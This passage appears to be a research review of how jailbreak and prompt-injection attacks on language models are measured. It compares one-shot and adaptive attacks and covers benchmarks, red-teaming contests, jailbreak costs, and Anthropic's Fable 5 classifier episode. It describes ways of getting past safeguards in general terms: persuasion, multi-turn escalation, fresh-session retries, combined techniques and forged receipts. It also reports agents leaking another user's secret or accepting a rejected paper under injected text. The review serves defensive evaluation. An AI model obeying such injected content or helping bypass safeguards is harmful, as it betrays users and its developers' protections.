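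A safety test made up of these disguises would have missed most of the weakness that tree search found. The number of attempts is not the main reason, since a single persuasive input succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, while six disguises together succeeded on at most 1.0%. The disguises are well known, and Franco suggests that safety training has largely taught models to resist them.

The exact success rates depend on the judges. The June version used three judges and required two to agree, which put tree search at 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. After the revision, the rates were 8.5% and 5.0%.

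### How much searching the attacks needed

In tree search, 54% of the successes on Fable 5.1 and 52% of those on Fable 5 came in the first round, although the Fable 5 figure predates the stricter judging, which cut that model's total from 477 successes to 393. The attacker writes its first-round inputs before it has seen any answer, so feedback can explain at most about half of the successes. Some of the later ones might have come from extra tries alone.

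Franco concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns. But the search trees stopped after three rounds, so the study could not observe a deep search. Early successes do not establish this either, because any attack produces them when some requests are easier than others, as in the hypothetical Model C. Without its memory, MemoAttack more than tripled its success rate on Qwen3.5 when its limit rose from 20 attempts to 80. Opus 4.8 and the Fable models may not show a similar increase, but the rates of 5.0% to 8.8% come from a short search and could be higher in a longer one.

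On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive input did almost as well as tree search (7.6% against 8.8%). On requests about criminal and economic harm, the single input did better (15.7% against 11.3%). A strict one-shot evaluation of this model would have come close to the adaptive attack's result if it had used persuasion rather than encodings.

The jump from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Franco switched to a newer attacker model in between. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly and could not have made the target safer, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is reasonable evidence that the two targets differ, but it doesn't show by how much. Tree search can make up for a weak attacker model with more tries and one-shot persuasion cannot, so a better attacker model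 could help persuasion much more. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

None of the four attacks carried anything over from one request to the next, although the attacker could have learned a good deal. Across the tree search and persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, 45.6% succeeded when the subject was psychological manipulation, but none succeeded on subjects such as exploit development. An attacker with memory might have noticed which kinds of framing worked, or that persuasion was the better opening for requests about crime. The study didn't test such an attacker, so it cannot show how far experience would have raised the success rates.

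### Fifteen rounds against agents that read untrusted content

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found a much wider gap between one attempt and many. Its 21 scenarios cover prompt injection and related attacks on agents. In each, the target agent has a job, such as assessing vendors or summarising reviews of a paper, and the attacker controls some of the text it reads. The attacker wins if the target breaks a specific rule, for example by accepting a paper that scored below the threshold. A program checks the output, so the result does not depend on a judge model. The agents only write their decisions and have no real tools to act on them.

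Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. Every pairing ran every scenario five times, for a total of 945 runs of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker saw its earlier inputs and the target's answers, but the target started each round in a new session with no memory of earlier rounds. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

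| Target | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The ICML conference abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. With either set of figures, scoring only the first round would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. The overall success rate was still rising when the runs ended.

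The first-round scores are low partly by design. While developing the scenarios, Jain and colleagues revised them so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a scenario in which the first input usually succeeded would not have suited that aim. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can pass a one-shot test and fail a longer one, but it does not show how often this happens across the tasks agents do in practice.

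Repetition alone might explain some of the rise. The attacker succeeded in the first round in three of the 945 runs (0.32%). At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in no more than 4.7% of runs, but the attacker actually succeeded in 11.4%. Three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely, however. The data are also consistent with a rate of 0.9%, at which repetition alone could produce a success in as many as 13% of runs.

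In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers no record of their earlier attempts or the target's answers. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 runs, while attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36. Both groups had 15 attempts per run. An attacker without a record cannot tell which inputs it has already tried, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding repetition rather than from learning how the target responds. The benefit also depended on the attacker model, since Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for the other two.

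The attacker also gained from the target's lack of memory. In another test on three scenarios, Opus 4.6, as the attacker, succeeded in 57% of runs when each attempt opened a new session and in 31% when the target could see the earlier rounds. The attacker's instructions still described a target that forgets. When Jain and colleagues rewrote them for a continuous conversation, the rate was 15%, so mistaken instructions do not explain the lower success. An attacker who can open new sessions can learn from each refusal without letting the target learn too.

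These attackers discarded their experience after each run, but some of it would have been useful in later runs. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful runs and replayed each sequence three times against all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4. Here too, attacks developed on a harder target transferred better.

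The headline figure overstates how much using several attacker models helped. For each target, the three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone (up to 2.4 in the ICML abstract). But they had three times as many runs, and two inputs counted as distinct unless they matched exactly. In the paper's full results, the best attacker against Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in seven scenarios, and the other two added none. Against GPT-5.4, the others added one scenario to the best attacker's eight, and against Gemini they added three to the best attacker's nine. A single strong attacker thus found most of the vulnerable scenarios, although five runs per pairing could easily miss a rare success.

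Repeated attempts do not always change the result. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that prompt injection in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the same kind of attack worked on 17.8% of single attempts and had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. If every case had the same 17.8% chance on each attempt, the attack would have succeeded in virtually all of them long before the 200th, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

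*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used automatic tools to refine harmful prompts for small open models. The average danger score of Qwen 3 8B's answers rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools optimised that score directly, so the increase may overstate the real danger.

A developer cannot correct a one-shot score by multiplying it by a standard factor. Testing Fable 5.1 with a single persuasive input missed almost nothing that repeated attempts found, but testing an agent in *Adaptive Adversaries* with only the opening input missed nearly everything.

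### Whether one attempt ranks models correctly

Even if one-shot scores are too low, they could still show which of two models is safer. In Franco's study, one-shot persuasion and tree search gave the same overall ranking, with Fable 5 safest, Opus 4.8 second and Fable 5.1 last. But the gaps were much larger under persuasion, where the success rate on Fable 5.1 was 18 times the rate on Fable 5 and two and a half times the rate on Opus 4.8. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were practically tied, with 667 and 685 successes.

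Fable 5's lead under tree search may partly reflect how often it returned an empty answer, which it did for 44% of the attacks in the comparison, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among requests that drew an answer, tree search succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco takes this to mean that the two are about equally robust to search when they answer. But an empty answer is no use to an attacker, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is still the relevant one for security. The order of the other two models depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an attack as successful. If two were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the weakest of the three across both attacks.

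On child-safety requests, Fable 5.1 appears the least safe of the three models under one-shot persuasion but is the safest under tree search, a reversal that the overall order doesn't show. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.1% of these requests against Fable 5, 2.9% against Opus 4.8 and 4.6% against Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded on 10.2%, 18.6% and 5.5% respectively. A company that relied on the one-shot test to choose a model for a service used by children would choose the wrong one.

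In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the first round barely ranked the three models, because attacks succeeded 0% of the time against two of them and 1% against the third. Fifteen rounds separated them, but the ranking depended on the scenario. In one scenario, the target's context includes a secret from another user's session. In a repeat with 60 runs per target, Opus 4.6 revealed it in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, the attacker invents corrected review scores for a rejected paper. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus 4.6 in none. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material. This eliminated the successful attacks in the paper-review scenario but had no effect on the leaks of the secret, which suggests that the two weaknesses have separate causes.

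Averages over all the scenarios are less reliable for ranking the models. After 15 rounds, Opus 4.6 averaged 7.9% and GPT-5.4 averaged 9.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. A broader check, which looked for protected information anywhere in the output, reversed their order, with 15.2% for Opus 4.6 and 10.8% for GPT-5.4.

Two smaller comparisons show that models that tie on the first attempt can differ widely over several turns. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), four models resisted every single-turn attack. When the attacker divided each request over four turns, with a monitor watching the conversation, the success rates on these models ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on medical safety. They gave unsafe answers at similar rates on the first turn, 34.8% and 31.8%, but by the fourth the rates differed by a factor of 19.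 Claude recognised the manipulation more often as the conversation continued, naming it in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The widest comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), in which Cisco tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Cisco sells a security product for AI systems and links the findings to it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. The table gives attack success rates for eight of the models.

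| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranks far ahead of Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn test, but Nova 2 Lite ranks ahead of all the other models on the multi-turn test. The two versions of Grok are the same model with reasoning turned on or off. Turning it on lowered the single-turn rate by 10 points and the multi-turn rate by 45, so a single-turn test alone would have greatly understated its effect.

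The three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. This would be impossible if both tests had started with the same inputs and the multi-turn test had counted a success at any turn, because further turns can only add successes. The result must therefore come from a difference between the tests. Conley and Chang used separate sets of inputs, with techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase in the single-turn test and role-play and gradual escalation in the multi-turn test. The subjects they highlight also differ. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the weakest areas in the single-turn test, while the multi-turn categories included murder and attempts to extract the system prompt. The Nova models may be especially weak against some single-turn inputs that the multi-turn attackers never tried.

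The same mismatch weakens the results for models that did worse over several turns. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase reflects both the extra turns and the different attacks. Conley and Chang also deliberately included prompts with high success rates and did not recheck the labels that recorded each success. The percentages therefore describe this collection of attacks rather than the risk in ordinary use.

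*SEMA-Auto* (2026) counts a success only at the final turn, because counting one at any turn would give an attacker several chances, much like repeated single attempts. To find out whether conversation itself helps an attacker, researchers would have to compare a five-turn attack with five separate attempts at the same request.

When conversation does help the attacker, a single technique may be responsible. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that authorise payments. Attacks using forged receipts caused an unauthorised transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn trials. Other kinds of attack had success rates close to zero in both settings. A developer who saw only the average across all attacks would not know that one fix might remove most of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results.

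High and low one-shot scores therefore have different uses for a buyer comparing models. Nova 2 Lite's 34% is a real weakness, because an attacker can exploit it with a single input regardless of how the model handles longer attacks. GPT-5.4's 2.7% does not rule out a high failure rate under longer attacks. Models that scored zero on one attempt failed 5% to 76% of longer attacks, and their one-shot scores gave no indication of which would resist longer attacks better.

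## Fixed tests built from what attackers already know

Evaluators still have to choose what to send in a test that allows one attempt per request. In Franco's study, a single persuasive input did better than six well-known disguises. A static attack can also draw on a lot of experience, because a program can replay in seconds a jailbreak that took a skilled person days to develop. A fixed test with enough of these attacks covers part of what an experienced attacker could do, even though the test doesn't learn.

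### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a test of this kind in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The test includes 67 jailbreak techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and social media. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and 21 are additions that make the model more willing to answer, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 transform the input, for instance by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Each attack uses one core strategy, any selection of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

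Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts. At least one developer had not, as Struppek and colleagues found when an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because of the rewriting, the test's borrowings from earlier attackers are closer to the strategies in AutoDAN-Turbo's library than to a list of successful inputs.

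The test uses only static attacks, so it excludes any method that revises an attack after seeing the target's answers or that uses the target's internals. A language model may rewrite a request, but only once and without seeing the target's response. Timm and colleagues set these limits to keep the number of attempts manageable. The first round alone sent 1,500 attacks on 40 requests to four models, or 240,000 attempts, and a separate search for each attack would have multiplied that number. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can work particularly well against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to plateau.

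The requests cover chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Each attack is first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeds on at least half, it is tested on 24 others, and if it succeeds on at least half of those, it is tested on all 72. An attack that succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counts as a universal jailbreak. A model's total includes every attack that meets this threshold in at least one domain.

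The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Plain requests that succeeded (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
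| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The static jailbreaks easily separated Gemini 3.1 Pro from GPT-5.6 Sol, while plain requests could not, even with ten tries at each request. This is the best argument for keeping fixed tests. They are cheap enough to run on every new model, and every model faces the same attacks. A failure is also hard to dispute, because it shows a weakness that people can exploit without any skill of their own.

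FAR.AI also turned the test into a Minimal Standard, under which developers should stop these techniques, and combinations that are easy to find, from reliably producing harmful help in the five domains. The necessary defences are public, and other developers already use them. Passing proves much less than failing does, and FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

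The counts are probably too low. On 600 human-labelled answers, the automated judge missed 24% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If it missed harmful answers at the same rate for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The large totals for Grok and Gemini suggest that the miss rate was less even than that, but some universal jailbreaks must have scored below 75%. The judge also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

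### What the red-teamer's experience added

The random and expert attacks used the same 67 techniques and spread them evenly over the 23 core strategies. They differed in the additions, transformations and follow-ups that accompanied each core strategy. These were picked at random for the random attacks, while the red-teamer chose them for the expert attacks based on a sense of what tends to work.

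Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, about 12 times the share of random attacks (6.3%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert share was 46%, about 26 times the random share (1.8%). No attack in either set changed during the test, and Timm and colleagues did not tune the expert set to any model or domain. The expert attacks used what the red-teamer had learned beforehand, so even a fixed list benefited from that learning.

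These ratios overstate how much better each attack became. They count attacks that cross a threshold, so a moderate improvement can move many attacks across it. For example, raising every attack's success rate from 70% to 80% of requests would change the count from none of them to all of them. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since it includes techniques that make an attack worse. The expert set reflects one person's judgement, and another red-teamer might have done much better or much worse.

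A program might have learned some of the same lessons. For each technique, Timm and colleagues compared the random attacks that used it with those that didn't. They highlight five techniques that the red-teamer used far more often than chance, and all five raised the success rate. Five others that the red-teamer left out had little effect or lowered it. An attacker with memory could calculate these effects from the first 1,000 attacks and use them to build the next 500. Comparing that batch with the red-teamer's would show how much of the advantage depends on human experience.

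### What a universal jailbreak costs

On the leaderboard, a universal jailbreak found by random search cost an average of about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, and many of the jailbreaks may be variations on the same idea.

The report's appendix therefore models an attacker who takes candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors face a longer test of 103 attempts in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with conventional error rates. The expected cost is

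price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor.

The number of attempts per candidate ranges from 8 to 103, depending on how many candidates survive the first screen. The redundancy factor is 1 when the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they share more techniques. Ten versions of one attack give a random searcher fewer separate chances than ten unrelated attacks do.

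By this method, a universal jailbreak in four of the domains costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search found none in biology for either model, and the expert attacks included none in biology for Grok. The launch statement's claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain is therefore wrong.

The two methods agree on which model is cheaper to break but disagree on which domain is cheapest. For Grok, cybersecurity is the cheapest of the four domains by the simple average, at $24, and the most expensive by the search model, at $206. A developer using these prices to decide what to fix first would need to know which method produced them.

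When the search finds nothing, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound instead. Suppose a share *p* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random draws contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls below 5% once *pn* exceeds about 3. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.3%, so that a random searcher would need at least 333 candidates on average. Timm and colleagues convert this into a cost of more than $14,200, which they report for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain.

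This bound depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's defences. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks on Fable 5 without success, the bound would have doubled, but the model would have been no safer. The bound is also the same for both models, so it cannot show which is stronger.

The $14,200 bound may also be too high. It is the same with or without the eight-request screen, even though skipping the screen makes the search five to eleven times as expensive on Grok and Gemini. By the published formula, screening should lower the bound too. More importantly, the bound applies only to an attacker who draws at random from these techniques. An attacker who revises failed attempts, or who knows a technique outside the 67, could pay far less.

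### Whether cheap attacks find the right weak points

Random attacks greatly underestimated what the red-teamer's choices could do, but they might still show a developer where a model is most vulnerable. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of two models (Grok and Gemini) and five domains by average success rate, once under random attacks and once under expert ones. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. They conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new kinds.

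If this holds more widely, a developer could use a cheap random test to find the weakest domains and then focus its experts' time there. But ten pairs from two models are weak evidence, and part of the correlation may reflect Grok being weaker than Gemini overall. If all of Grok's domains ranked above all of Gemini's in both lists, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the order of domains within each model were unrelated between the lists. The observed correlation of 0.93 therefore suggests some agreement about domains too, but less than it first appears to.

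The two sets of attacks also drew on the same techniques, so they were likely to expose similar weaknesses. A different kind of attack can change the ranking, as tree search did for the Claude models on child-safety requests in Franco's study. The correlation therefore supports using random combinations to predict the results of better combinations of the same techniques, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that adapt.

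### Attacks collected from public contests

FAR.AI's test relies on techniques that attackers have published. Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays people to find new ones. Participants in its public Arena contests try to break anonymous models, and the company uses the successful attacks to build its own benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes.

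Contestants can adapt to each answer and carry lessons from one target to the next. In a month-long contest run with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. This is a cheap way for the company to collect experience because most of the contestants' time is unpaid.

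According to the tracker's figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt, so a long conversation that ends in one success lowers the rate.

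The tracker uses fixed tests to compare models. Two of its benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, scoring each of 54 models by the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

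These one-shot scores reflect attackers' experience, so they are more informative than the same percentages for plain requests. But they don't measure what happens with more tries. After 100 attempts, a chemical score of 1.4% could become anything from 1.4% to 76%, and a score of 5.7% anything from 5.7% to almost 100%, where the upper figures come from the formula for independent attempts. The lower score is better, but it does not guarantee that GPT-6.2 Astra would still be ahead after 100 attempts.

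An average over many attacks can also hide the best one. A score of 1.4% could mean that every attack works 1.4% of the time, or that one attack in 70 always works and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who had learned which attack works would succeed on every request. FAR.AI reports the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks, which would distinguish the two cases.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October 2026.

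### What secrecy protects

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they do not end up in training data. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include published attacks. A model can then learn to refuse those prompts while remaining vulnerable to similar ones, so its score improves more than its security does.

F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* cites a study of guardrails, models that screen text for attacks. One guardrail, Qwen3Guard-8B, detected about 91% of attacks in public benchmarks but 33.8% of attacks it had not encountered before. F5's own researchers also found that models resisted public attack sets much better than new variations of the same attacks. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The new attacks may also have been harder, in which case familiarity with the benchmarks would not explain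 the whole drop. Researchers could check this by testing old and new attacks on a model trained before either set existed.

The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is more exposed to this problem because it combines four public evaluations with one of its own. It does guard against models improving their scores by refusing more of everything, since it also tests harmless requests and penalises models that refuse them. FAR.AI's count has no such check. Anthropic's interface blocked every plain harmful request to Fable 5 before the model could answer, but the test doesn't show how many legitimate questions about chemistry or security the interface would also block.

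Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the requests, the attacks or the judge's decisions. It protects the wording of an attack better than the idea behind it, because contestants remember what worked and may use or share it elsewhere. Dozens of researchers can also study the entries. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large prompt-injection contest, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To test a closed model, Gray Swan also has to send its private items to the developer's servers.

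FAR.AI chose to be more open. It publishes the general types of technique but withholds details of the successful attacks, and it gave the affected developers an unredacted report before release. It can keep the test useful afterwards by drawing new combinations from the same 100 million. To do well on a fresh sample, a developer would have to resist the techniques themselves, because blocking the 1,500 old attacks would not be enough.

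### How a fixed test ages

Even a secret test loses value as models improve. FAR.AI's first leaderboard listed no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or their successors, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could not show whether Anthropic and OpenAI had made their newer models safer. It still revealed differences between Grok versions. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the other domains were as vulnerable as before or more so.

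A model can also score zero on a fixed test and still have weaknesses that skilled people find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies described models for which the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though the testers still broke every system. Jailbreaks that took ten minutes to find at the start of that period could easily all have failed by the end. Davies argues that attackers and defenders evolve together, and attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve.

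In another talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou objects more strongly, arguing that benchmarks with fixed tasks and attacks that do not adapt give a false sense of security. Zou presents the Arena as the remedy. The company's tracker only partly follows this advice, because it keeps the attacks contestants developed but not their ability to change an attack when it fails.

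New contests can supply fresh attacks for these tests, but some successful attacks are more useful than others. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that attacks developed against the more robust models in one contest were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A test for next year's models should therefore draw mainly on attacks that beat this year's most robust models, though these attacks are the rarest and take the most skill to find.

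Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents now require more technical knowledge, and fewer people are able and willing to make them.

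## Deployed safeguards, where the defender also learns

In most of the experiments so far, the target never changed. But a company that runs its own model can see attacks and respond to them. It can add classifiers that block whatever looks harmful, and retrain them when somebody reports a jailbreak. It can also close the accounts of people who keep trying, and search its records for patterns that no single query would reveal. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of these options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that users can disable the filters on an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot patch their copies.

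### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. It gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

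The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

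The developer ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* confirms the dates and Amazon's role, and adds that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use. Anthropic says it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets past them may still not reach anything dangerous. It says the Amazon technique fell within this safety margin. That explanation fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block.

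Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

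The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. It comes from testing against a static attack, which Nasr and colleagues criticise, and an attacker who rewrites the technique might do much better. To prepare for further attacks, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, invites outside researchers to submit new ones, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

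Anthropic also reports that several groups, including AISI, spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5 before release and found no universal jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tree search succeeded on 5% of requests. The two results are compatible, since each of those successes may have unlocked only one request.

### Grading how reusable a jailbreak is

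Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon finding. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes, including capability gain and ease of weaponization. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than already available tools would. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.

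The other two axes measure how reusable the jailbreak is. Breadth counts the distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0. Breadth corresponds to how well a technique transfers between requests, and discoverability to how easily experience passes from one attacker to another.

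The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. The total can change even if the model doesn't, because publishing a secret jailbreak raises its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum. The capability gain score can change too. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. This would have been a severe finding before anyone else knew of the vulnerability, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output scores CJS-0.

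No axis measures whether a jailbreak transfers to other models or to the next version, even though an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek's new release. Graders can partly correct for this by raising the level if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

A bigger weakness is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is graded CJS-0, however broad or public the technique is. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would presumably get this grade. The rule makes sense if the demonstration shows everything the technique can do, but researchers may report a jailbreak as soon as it works on something minor, while an attacker would go on to try harder tasks.

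### Expert time

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In December 2025, Davies, who leads this work, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The developer had built dedicated defences for biological requests. An average over all subjects would have hidden both the strength of those defences and the weakness elsewhere.

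Davies also reported that, for biological misuse only, the time testers took to break a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but they had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time somebody else had spent inventing the first attack. The increase of about 40 times shows that existing experience had stopped working on the better-defended model, but it does not show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder.

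Another attacker with a copy of the new jailbreak could have used it without spending those seven hours, at least until the developer blocked it. The testers also drew on experience, since Davies' team had been attacking frontier models for two years. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attackers as well as the target.

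Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to get past the safeguards for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies' team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Strong defences may therefore be spreading beyond biology, though one result on one model is weak evidence.

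### Patching from a few examples

A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak can try to limit how long each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can learn from one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including PAIR. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering a range of harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then trained an input classifier on the imitations and ordinary conversations.

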